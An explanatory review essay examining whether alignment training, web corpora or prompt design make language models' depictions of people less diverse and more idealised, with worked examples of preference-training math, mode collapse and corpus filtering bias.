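# Does Alignment Training Make Language Models' Depictions of People and Societies Less Diverse?

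## The claim, the rival explanations and the terms needed to test them

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Companies train these models further to answer questions and follow instructions, then release them as chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask chatbots for stories, for imaginary customers to test a product on, and for stand-ins for voters or discussion group members in social research. Much of this works only if the output has enough *representational diversity*, the range of people, circumstances and viewpoints that appears across it. Some researchers think it has too little, and that the people and societies in it are too nice. They usually suspect that the cause is *alignment training*, the part of training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

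In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had models invent the participants for simulated chatrooms. They asked for a social identity that was "ordinary, common, diverse" and in line with real social distributions. One answer was a 34-year-old middle-class woman who lived in a suburb of a mid-sized city and worked as a marketing coordinator at a local company. She is plausible as an individual, but there is a problem if a researcher requests a thousand people this way and gets many professionals and hardly any farm labourers. Bian and colleagues attribute the pattern to "alignment-driven optimization", though they also find that books mention professionals far more than manual workers, and they concede that their account of the mechanism is "correlational rather than causal".

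Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue more firmly that training data contribute to a skew towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that alignment "significantly amplifies" it. They worry about *erasure*, where a model's outputs consistently omit certain perspectives, and *reification*, where the outputs flatten a complex identity into a stereotype. "Amplifies" is a causal claim, and establishing it requires measuring the skew before and after alignment with nothing else changed, but in practice a great deal else changes.

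### From raw text to chatbot

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and released the data and a saved copy of the model for each stage. Many other developers follow broadly the same order:

1. *Pretraining.* The model learns to predict text, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from crawled sources, academic PDFs and other collections. Two shorter rounds follow. *Midtraining*, on 100 billion tokens, strengthens mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further extension lets the model handle long documents. The outcome is the *base model*.
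2. *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).* The model learns to imitate example answers.
3. *Preference training.* The model learns from judgements of which answer is better. Developers do this by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method in Olmo 3.
4. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).* A program checks the model's answers, typically in mathematics or code, and training rewards the correct ones.

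*Post-training* is all the training that follows the base model, and it produces the *instruction-tuned model* that the public uses. Alignment training is only one part of it. The Olmo 3 team also trained the Instruct version for function calling (the use of outside software) and for concise answers. A model trained to be brief will presumably put fewer odd details into a character sketch, even without any training for harmlessness.

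Researchers nevertheless often compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version and call the difference the effect of alignment. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of partisan structure inside Llama 3.1 8B, explains the reasoning: alignment did not create the structure if it already exists in the base model, and any structure that alignment did create is an artefact of that process. The first inference is sound and useful. But the study also treats the comparison as a way to "isolate the effect of alignment training", which goes too far, because a trait that appears only in the tuned model could come from any part of post-training.

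*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows two versions of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct, through the same sequence of training methods with different data. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, when it imitated reasoning traces from two other models. Preference training reduced variety far more in Instruct than in Think. The data therefore matter as well as the method, and most people who blame alignment don't mean imitating two reasoning models. On tasks with checkable answers, part of the loss was the removal of wrong answers, which is desirable.

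Base models are an imperfect baseline for measuring the effects of alignment training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, so a comparison that starts from their base model may understate the effect of such data. Many other models have no public base version. The developers of Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of Olmo 3, had not released one when Ettinger and colleagues wrote, and the companies behind the leading chatbots keep theirs private. Evidence about causes therefore comes largely from small open models, while complaints about sanitised depictions of people often concern big commercial ones.

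### Narrowing, idealisation and loss of steerability

People who say that models sanitise human life may mean several things. *Narrowing* is a loss of spread, so that outputs resemble one another more than they should. *Idealisation* is a shift of the average towards the pleasant, prestigious or harmonious, compared with a stated human or statistical benchmark. *Loss of steerability* means that the model becomes worse at taking on a perspective or identity when prompted.

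Narrowing and idealisation can occur separately. Suppose a researcher collects 100 generated characters and scores how comfortable each one's life is from 0 to 10.

| Set of 100 characters | Scores | Average | Typical gap between two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark population | 20 each at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Idealised, not narrowed | 20 each at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Narrowed, not idealised | 10 at 4, 80 at 5, 10 at 6 | 5 | 0.4 |

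In the idealised set, everyone has moved up two points. Nobody is badly off any more, but the characters differ from one another exactly as much as before, so a measure of variety would not show the change. The narrowed set consists of 100 nearly interchangeable people whose average has not risen, so a researcher who checked only the average would miss the problem.

The two faults can also occur together simply because scores have a ceiling. If everyone in the benchmark population gains five points and scores are capped at 10, the scores become 8, 9, 10, 10 and 10. The average rises to 9.4 and the typical gap halves to 0.8. A strong enough push towards pleasantness reduces variety by itself, so finding both faults in a model is not evidence of two causes.

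The table describes *default behaviour*, what a model produces when the prompt names no perspective or type of person, so neither the average nor the gap shows how well a model responds when a user asks for a bankrupt farmer with a grudge. A model whose default characters all score 5 might still write that farmer superbly. *Steerability*, the ability to follow such requests, needs its own test. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tests it with more than 90 tasks. In many of them, a model sees a few examples, such as one person's earlier answers, and must predict what comes next. Across three model families, the instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate than the base version in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. On ordinary capability tests, which also included examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 cases and fell in 2.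 The tuned models could still use examples, but they were worse at overriding their default predictions to match them.

That is good evidence that models lose some ability to be steered by example. Following a plain request to depict a bankrupt farmer is a different skill, and instruction-tuned models may well be better at it. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't show that alignment training in particular caused the loss.

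Idealisation is harder to measure, because someone has to say what the unshifted average would be. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, let the model supply it. They asked GPT-4 in separate conversations for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, for the ideal number, and for the first number that came to mind, which they call the sample. They then computed how far the sample had moved from the average towards the ideal:

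$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{average} - \text{sample}}{\text{average} - \text{ideal}}$$

With randomness switched off, the average was 3.5 hours, the ideal was 2 and the sample was 2.5, so the sample was two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. In the main run, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 quantities.

There is some reason to doubt this count. When asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4 often gave one near three whatever the subject, such as 3.7 calories in a day, 3.6 glances at a phone or 2.88 dollars of tax fraud. The ideal for most of the bad habits on the list is zero, so a tendency to give small numbers would look like a pull towards the ideal. A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby, "glubbing", gave the model 100 sample values with an average of about 45 hours, and attached good grades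 to either high or low values. The model's picks moved towards whichever end had the good grades. The group's later paper, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), extends the finding to 500 concepts and 15 models and reports a stronger pull in larger models and after RLHF or instruction tuning. The group says it has separated the two possible sources of the ideals, pretraining text and RLHF, "only coarsely so far".

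### Alignment training, web corpora or prompt design

There are three main explanations for sanitised depictions. The alignment explanation is that people who compare answers tend to prefer agreeable ones, so training on their preferences pushes the model towards depicting agreeable people and harmonious societies. The corpus explanation is that the bias comes from the pretraining text, which features lawyers and designers much more than cleaners. The prompt explanation is that the model could produce a wider range of depictions, but the wording or format of the request prevents this. Taken alone, each explanation makes different predictions.

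| Explanation | In the base model | In the training data | After rewording the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Little skew; it appears during post-training | Example answers and preference judgements favour the pleasant | Limited change, since the skew is in the trained model |
| Web corpora | Much the same skew as in the finished chatbot | The pretraining text already has the skew | Change only towards kinds of people the text covers well |
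| Prompt design | Skew that comes and goes with the wording | No particular skew needed | Large change in the very same model |

Comparing a chatbot with its base model is the best way to separate the effects of alignment training from those of the training corpora. But the base model is hard to test because it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Researchers often have to give the base model the opening of a document and the chatbot a request, so the prompt differs as well as the training. Rewording the prompt for a single model is a cleaner comparison because the training stays fixed.

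The marketing coordinator shows why prompt design should be considered as an explanation. Bian and colleagues asked for one specific identity at a time. One person can't be "diverse" but can be "ordinary" or "common", and both words describe somebody typical. A model that follows those words faithfully a hundred times will return a hundred typical people. But the researchers also asked for real social distribution patterns, and a suburban marketing coordinator is hardly typical of the world's workers, so the prompt explains only some of the sameness.

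Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of format directly in *The Price of Format*. Chat software normally wraps a request in a *template*, a set of hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Yun and colleagues sent the same requests to five instruction-tuned models with and without the template. Diversity was higher without it in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. In one demonstration, they generated 1,024 random news headlines each way. The headlines generated without the template covered a broad mix of topics, including sport, health and politics, while those generated with it were overwhelmingly about science.

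This is strong evidence that format matters, but weaker evidence against the other explanations than it seems. Yun and colleagues suspect that the models learned the habit during instruction tuning, from repeatedly seeing the same template. If they are right, the prompt triggers a response that post-training taught, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two is the real cause. Corpora and alignment can also combine. Peter and Devlin's word "amplifies" implies that a skew in the base model grows later.

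### The choice of benchmark

The size of the skew that each explanation must account for depends on the benchmark. A hypothetical model might make 30% of its characters professionals before post-training and 60% afterwards. Professionals hold 10.4% of the world's jobs, according to the International Labour Organization figures that Bian and colleagues use. By that benchmark, the base model already has nearly three times the true share, and post-training widens the gap. But Bian and colleagues also counted occupation words in Google Books, where professionals make up 52.2% of the mentions. By that benchmark, the base model has too few professionals and the post-trained model has slightly too many. The same outputs can therefore support either the claim that the skew began in the training corpus or the claim that post-training restored the share found in books, depending on the benchmark.

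A census can supply several benchmarks, and the right one depends on the setting. The global share of subsistence farmers is irrelevant to a user who wants a story set in a rich country's suburb. Some people would rather judge models against a fair ideal than against a census or human writing. For example, they may want half of a model's fictional engineers to be women, whatever the labour statistics show. In any country where most engineers are men, a model that meets this standard depicts a higher share of women engineers than the census records, so critics can disagree about whether it has corrected the picture or distorted it.

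Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task's objective. Variation is welcome in brainstorming but is an error in answers to a question about a capital city. For depictions of people, Dhingra also distinguishes erasure, where a group is absent from the output, from stereotyping, where it appears only in fixed roles. Matching the output to census proportions corrects erasure at best, because a model could include the right number of farm labourers and still make every one of them weather-beaten and wise.

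### How researchers measure variety and tone

The standard measure of *semantic diversity* relies on an embedding model, a separate program that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $k$ answers to one prompt, with lists $e_1$ to $e_k$, the score is the average distance over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

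The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a score of zero means that the embedding model detects no difference between the answers.

A diversity score based on embeddings reflects only the differences that the embedding model registers. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine essays on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the human essays scored 0.825 and the machine essays 0.824. With one for style, the human essays scored 0.348 and the machine essays 0.089, a difference that a study using only the first model would have missed. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found, for answers to mathematics problems, that cosine distance registers coarse surface differences but does not reliably capture differences in approach. The result was the same with four different embedding models. If it carries over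 to fiction, stories that repeat one plot could score as diverse because their names and towns differ.

Diversity scores are also hard to interpret. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reports that average similarity fell by 0.2 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and that a reader can conclude from this only that diversity rose "to some degree". Bad writing can inflate the score too. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) insists that a useful measure has to reward variety independently of quality, and even human judges tend to confuse the two. Base models wander off the subject more often than chatbots do, so some of the diversity that post-training appears to remove may be rambling.

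Bian and colleagues measure tone with VADER, a program that scores text for positive or negative emotion using a dictionary of rated words. It takes little computation and is consistent, but it responds to vocabulary rather than to the lives described. Positive words can appear in a disagreement, as in "Great point, but I completely disagree." A description of a cheerful street sweeper can also score as high as one of a cheerful surgeon, so testing whether models leave out street sweepers requires counting occupations.

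## How preference training can narrow what a model writes

In preference training, a rater typically sees two answers to one request and picks the better one. In RLHF, developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores any answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. DPO needs no separate reward model but has the same objective, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* Researchers can therefore derive mathematically what a perfectly trained model would write.

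If high scores were the only goal, the model could simply give the top-scoring answer every time. Developers also want it to keep the coherence it already has, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The starting model has often been through SFT already, but theoretical work usually calls it the base model. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

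Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the base model writes answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new probability and $r(y)$ is the reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they move apart. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use the same letter for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse. The values of $\beta$ below all follow the convention in the formula.)

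At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot help. So $r(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$, the marginal value of an answer apart from a constant, must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_z \pi_0(z)\,e^{\beta r(z)}}$$

After preference training, the probability of a response is proportional to its base probability times $e^{\beta r}$. Suppose a user asks for a character from a small town, and the model can produce only four such characters.

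| Portrayal | Reward | Base model | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented schoolteacher | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.757 | 0.905 |
| Nurse worn out by night shifts | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Welder out of work | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| Bankrupt farmer with a grudge | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| *Chance that two outputs match* | | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

The raters behind these rewards like the nurse almost as much as the schoolteacher, but at $\beta=10$ the model writes the schoolteacher about 90% of the time and the farmer about once in 13,000 outputs. Raising $\beta$ from 5 to 10 greatly reduces variety but increases the average reward only from 0.94 to 0.98.

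### Small differences and exact ties

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives it and concludes that the penalty prevents *mode collapse*, the concentration of outputs on one or a few answers, because every answer the base model allows keeps some probability. Each answer does keep some probability, but a farmer with a one-in-13,000 chance of being written will almost never appear.

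GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimum often has a single mode, so even perfect training with unlimited computing power would reach only one. The optimal probabilities depend exponentially on the rewards, so a small difference in reward can produce a huge difference in probability. At $\beta=1000$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely answers about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. They find that the number of modes depends mostly on the strength of the penalty and how the rewards compare with the base probabilities. Some researchers have blamed the direction in which the penalty measures divergence and have tried the reverse, but GX-Chen and colleagues find that either direction can produce one mode or several.

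When all rewards are equal, $e^{\beta r}$ is the same for every answer and cancels, so the four portrayals stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for any $\beta$. Narrowing therefore depends on what raters reward, and favoring rarer portrayals could widen the range. At $\beta=10$, the farmer would become as common as the schoolteacher with a reward only 0.14 higher.

GX-Chen and colleagues count tied rewards as a second cause of collapse to a single mode, because when a rare answer and a common one earn equal rewards, training never makes the rare one more likely relative to the common one. They consider this a failure because they want all good answers to be likely. For depictions of people, it is a failure only if the base model's proportions were already wrong, and in that case the pretraining text is a more likely cause than the raters.

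Their own experiment suggests that training can narrow a model's output even when different answers earn equal rewards. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both and none for anything else. According to the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the base model already favoured.

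Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Training can reinforce an answer only when the model happens to write it, so the more common of two equally good answers receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. For plain reward maximisation they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

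where $p_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average. They conclude that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards, which is too strong. If every answer earns the same, each $a_i$ is zero and the equation predicts no movement, leaving only sampling noise. The feedback needs some worse answers to pull the average down. The number task had these, since the model also produced invalid outputs. So does nearly any real training run.

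### From a small majority to near-unanimity

Real rewards come from people who disagree. The standard reward model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the share $p$ of raters who prefer portrayal A to portrayal B into a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the base model writes both equally often, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

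In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give an example in which 80% of raters prefer one choice. At $\beta=10$, the trained model gives that choice 99.9999% of the time. The researchers put typical values of $\beta$ between 10 and 100, where even slim majorities dominate. A 55% majority becomes 88% at $\beta=10$, and a 51% majority becomes 98% at $\beta=100$. The model would reproduce the raters' proportions only at $\beta=1$.

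Pooling also hides why the raters were split. A 55% majority for the schoolteacher produces the same reward gap whether all the raters were nearly indifferent or 45% of them badly wanted the farmer.

This amplification is defensible when there is a right answer and raters sometimes miss it. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that is probably random error. Siding with the majority reduces such error, much as a vote among several doctors can correct one doctor's mistake. But if raters disagree because they like different characters, the minority's choices aren't mistakes, and siding with the majority removes real preferences from the data.

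### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Exact ties would at least preserve the base model's proportions at the optimum. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, doubt that raters produce many, because psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as the real merit of an answer plus a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

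Substituting this into the formula for the optimum raises the base probabilities to a power:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(y)}$$

Suppose the four portrayals have equal merit and $\alpha\beta=1$. Training squares the base probabilities and rescales them, which raises the schoolteacher from 40% to 53% and lowers the farmer from 10% to 3%, even if no rater is biased against farmers.

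To test for the bonus, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find answers more helpful if they were more likely under a base model, and the estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But likely text may also be clearer or better organised, so the raters' preference may partly reflect differences in quality that the correctness ratings don't capture, rather than bias.

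The size of the effect is even less certain. The HelpSteer result supports the direction of the bias far better than its strength, because the estimate of $\alpha$ uses log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=10$, the exponent would be 6.7, and the schoolteacher would appear in 87% of the outputs. But if the bonus depends on the average log-likelihood per token over a 100-token portrayal, the exponent falls to about 1.06 and the mix of outputs barely changes.

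Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training: prompting the model for several answers and the probability of each. They tried it on poems with Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1 70B. With an ordinary prompt, semantic diversity was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, compared with 45.4% for the base model. With the new prompt it stayed around 30%, so much of the variety was evidently still in the model. This is only weak evidence about whether typicality caused the narrowing, since asking for a list could help whatever the cause. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method performed about the same as, or worse than, asking for all the answers.

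### Narrowing without any reward

A model can lose variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference training begins. SFT raises the probability of the example answers, and if each prompt has only one example, a perfect fit gives that answer a probability of 1. In practice, models generalise across prompts instead of memorising each one, so they learn the range of answers in the whole example set.

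Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models write stories that began "Once upon a time", and used another model to label features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. Stories became more varied as base models got larger, but less varied as instruction-tuned models did. The models were official releases, so SFT was not necessarily responsible. In the group's own SFT runs, variety fell as the number of examples grew and as the model fitted them more closely. A larger model can imitate a narrow dataset better, which would explain why the larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories.

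Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that more examples had the opposite effect in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They compared how often two outputs match, as in the last row of the table above, with how often two people's answers do. On three large social surveys, three of their four instruction-tuned models started with typical match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After SFT on enough real survey responses, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started with too much variety, and SFT reduced it towards the human level.

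These results are consistent if SFT copies the spread of its training examples. Survey responses come from thousands of people, while many instruction datasets come from a handful of models. Such copying would also explain the heavy loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found when Olmo 3 Think imitated just two other models. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's matching rate and the target's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A close enough fit therefore guarantees about as much variety as the dataset has, though this may or may not resemble the variety of the world.

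### Changing the reward or the penalty

If the theory is right, changing what training rewards should change the variety of the output, even if the starting model and training algorithm stay the same. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) normally contrasts the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in a pool. They instead contrasted the most unusual of the good answers with the most ordinary of the bad ones.

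One task was to invent a random person with a first name, city of birth and occupation, and any correctly formatted answer earned full reward. The group generated 10,000 people with each model. For each attribute, it divided the number of different values by the number of correctly formatted outputs, then averaged the three shares. The average was 8.5% with ordinary DPO on freshly generated answers and 54.1% with the new pairs. The paper's headline figure of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points; in relative terms, variety rose more than sixfold. Quality did not visibly drop, with a score of 0.141 against 0.139 for ordinary DPO.

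This is good evidence that the choice of comparisons can determine whether preference training narrows a model. It also counts against the simple formula, which predicts that ordinary DPO would preserve the proportions of well-formatted descriptions of people, since all of them received the same reward. Yet the model trained with ordinary DPO produced fewer different values in total than the original model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though it had more than twice as many usable outputs. A feedback loop like the one Sinha and colleagues describe may be occurring here too.

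More variety did not make the invented population realistic. GPT-4o, tested for comparison, used only 38 occupations for its 10,000 people, while the most varied model used about 6,500. In a sample of 10,000 real workers, hundreds would share a job such as shop assistant or farm labourer. Training that rewards rare answers will make common jobs appear less often, along with the clichés.

The loss of quality appeared in a second task, where models listed five keywords for a story. One version of the method was 74.6% more varied than DPO and scored 6.4% lower on quality. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into full stories, that version's advantage in distinct words shrank to 15%, and its quality loss fell to 2%. The most aggressive version gained 30% in distinct words and lost about 7% in quality. These quality scores come from a reward model, which might give lower scores to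 unfamiliar writing.

Slocum and colleagues changed the penalty instead. The KL divergence combines two things: a reward for *entropy*, meaning spread-out probabilities, and a charge for writing text that the base model finds unlikely. They gave the two separate weights, here $h$ for entropy and $c$ for unlikely text, and the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{c/h}\,e^{r(y)/h}$$

When the two weights are equal, the formula reduces to the original, with $\beta=1/h$. For the small-town characters at $\beta=5$, both weights are 0.2. Doubling only $h$ lowers the schoolteacher from 76% to 56% and raises the farmer from 0.3% to nearly 4%, without changing the ranking.

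The group trained Mistral 7B this way and compared it with a DPO model sampled at a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes each choice of token more random. Their method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality on all nine combinations of three diversity measures and three quality measures. Against more refined sampling methods, it did better on six of the nine. Quality still fell when they pushed diversity far enough, and moderate settings gave the best results. In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard grade-school problems with 128 attempts each, the new method solved 10% more than DPO.

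This is a weaker test of the theory than the experiment with unusual pairs, because a bonus for entropy would spread out a model's answers whatever had narrowed them. The bonus also doesn't specifically target tone. In the sample stories that Slocum and colleagues print, the doctor is called Amelia in both DPO versions, and Alanna and Emma Hughes in the two from their method. All four doctors are devoted to a sick or ageing relative, though four stories are very weak evidence.

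Other remedies target different parts of the process:

- GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of rarer good answers until all good answers should be equally likely. In their number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, the best version gave 4.62 distinct kinds of answer instead of 3.96 for a standard method, but semantic diversity stayed at 0.193, below the original model's 0.220.
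- Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the answer occurs, which removes the advantage of being common. On a small grid with several equally good destinations, the standard method settled on one and theirs found them all.
- Springer and colleagues label pretraining documents by topic and other features, and then stop SFT from changing how the model chooses labels. This closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base version. It requires changes to pretraining, so nobody can add it to a finished model.
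- Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each viewpoint should appear and penalise departures from that mix. In a preliminary test, this moved the balance of views on one cultural value closer to the target while training pushed the model to one side of another.

The last method requires someone to choose the mix openly. The others are designed to increase variety, or to spread responses evenly over good answers, but they do not ensure that the people depicted resemble any actual population.

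### Why narrowing need not mean idealisation

The schoolteacher became the most common character in the worked example because the invented raters liked contented people. If they preferred grit and the four rewards were reversed, the model at $\beta=10$ would write the bankrupt farmer 77% of the time, the welder 21% and the schoolteacher about once in a thousand. The output would be much narrower than the base model's and also a good deal bleaker, because the mathematics favours whichever characters the raters prefer, pleasant or not.

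The theory supports only part of the alignment explanation. It gives good reasons to expect preference training to narrow what a model writes, at least when the penalty is weak and rewards are unequal. It predicts idealisation only if pleasant portrayals receive higher rewards. Researchers have to establish separately whether raters favour such portrayals, for instance from the sentiment of the answers raters chose.

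Raters' preference for familiar text could also produce idealisation indirectly. If the typical characters in the base model's output are pleasant, professional people, raters who merely like typical text will make such characters even more common. The base model learned what is typical from its pretraining text, so the alignment and corpus explanations would both be right.

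## What web corpora contribute before alignment begins

A base model starts as random numbers, so any pattern in the people it writes about must come from its training text. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) that every language model represents some *variety of language*, meaning the texts that certain people produce in certain settings at a certain time. Developers seldom describe which variety they have collected.

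A web corpus can misrepresent people in three ways. Writers write more about some lives than others, developers' filters discard some groups' text, and outsiders write much of the text about a group.

### Writers leave out ordinary life

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", though most races have more losers than winners. They attribute this to people omitting what a reader can assume and writing about what interests them. Such omissions can lead to false inferences. The reasoning program Cyc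 once derived that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database held only famous people from that time.

Reporting bias explains an excess of prestige much better than an absence of conflict. People write disproportionately often about winners, celebrities, and the professionals whom Bian and colleagues counted in Google Books, but also about murders and disasters. In Gordon and Van Durme's counts, plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006. A model that copied these frequencies would depict a society with too many winners and far too much crime.

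But the balance depends on the genre, and much of the web is promotional. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have a page about their creator. Organisations ran three quarters of them, and a company describing itself has little reason to mention its failures. More than half of the sites by individuals who stated a role belonged to people in arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that an active minority of users writes most web content, and that Western, educated and rich populations are overrepresented in that minority.

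Collecting more text may not help. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied image captions, where people write "at the game today!" without counting the spectators. They estimate that only 0.1% of about two billion captions described where one object was relative to another. Models with more parameters and more captions did not acquire the missing skills by default. Changing the instructions to caption writers worked better, producing two to three times as many mentions of number and position for the same images. The analogy is loose, but if a corpus lacks accounts of a caretaker's working day, someone may also need to ask for them.

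There is some evidence that models can partly overcome reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects, which writers rarely mention because they are obvious. Very large models overcame some of the bias that smaller ones had amplified. But the study tested answers to direct questions. A model could give the correct share of professionals in the workforce and still overrepresent them in its stories, because the stories it learned from did the same.

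### What filters remove

Raw web crawls are full of spam, duplicates and pornography, so developers filter them before training. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited one of the best-known filtered corpora, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), built from an April 2019 crawl. C4's developers had discarded every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words, mostly sexual terms and slurs. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions.

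The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations than mentions of other identities. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample and found that 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. In a larger sample of all the excluded documents, only 31% fell under largely sexual topics. Much of the rest concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

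The dialect figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on a classifier trained on tweets. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier on C4 and had three native speakers of African American Language check some of the texts it selected. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the 42% was probably not African American writing.

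The blocklist also can't be the main reason that such writing is scarce. Even without it, the classifier assigned only 0.11% of C4's documents to African American Language. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than filtering.

Newer open corpora rely more on rules about form and on automated judgements of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025) requires, among other things, that a document have between 50 and 100,000 words, few symbols and at least two very common words. Such rules affect social groups differently, even though none of them is about a social group. When Lucy and colleagues applied an earlier version, it removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' websites and 16% of pages from counsellors' websites, probably because shops and portfolios contain more pictures and product lists than prose.

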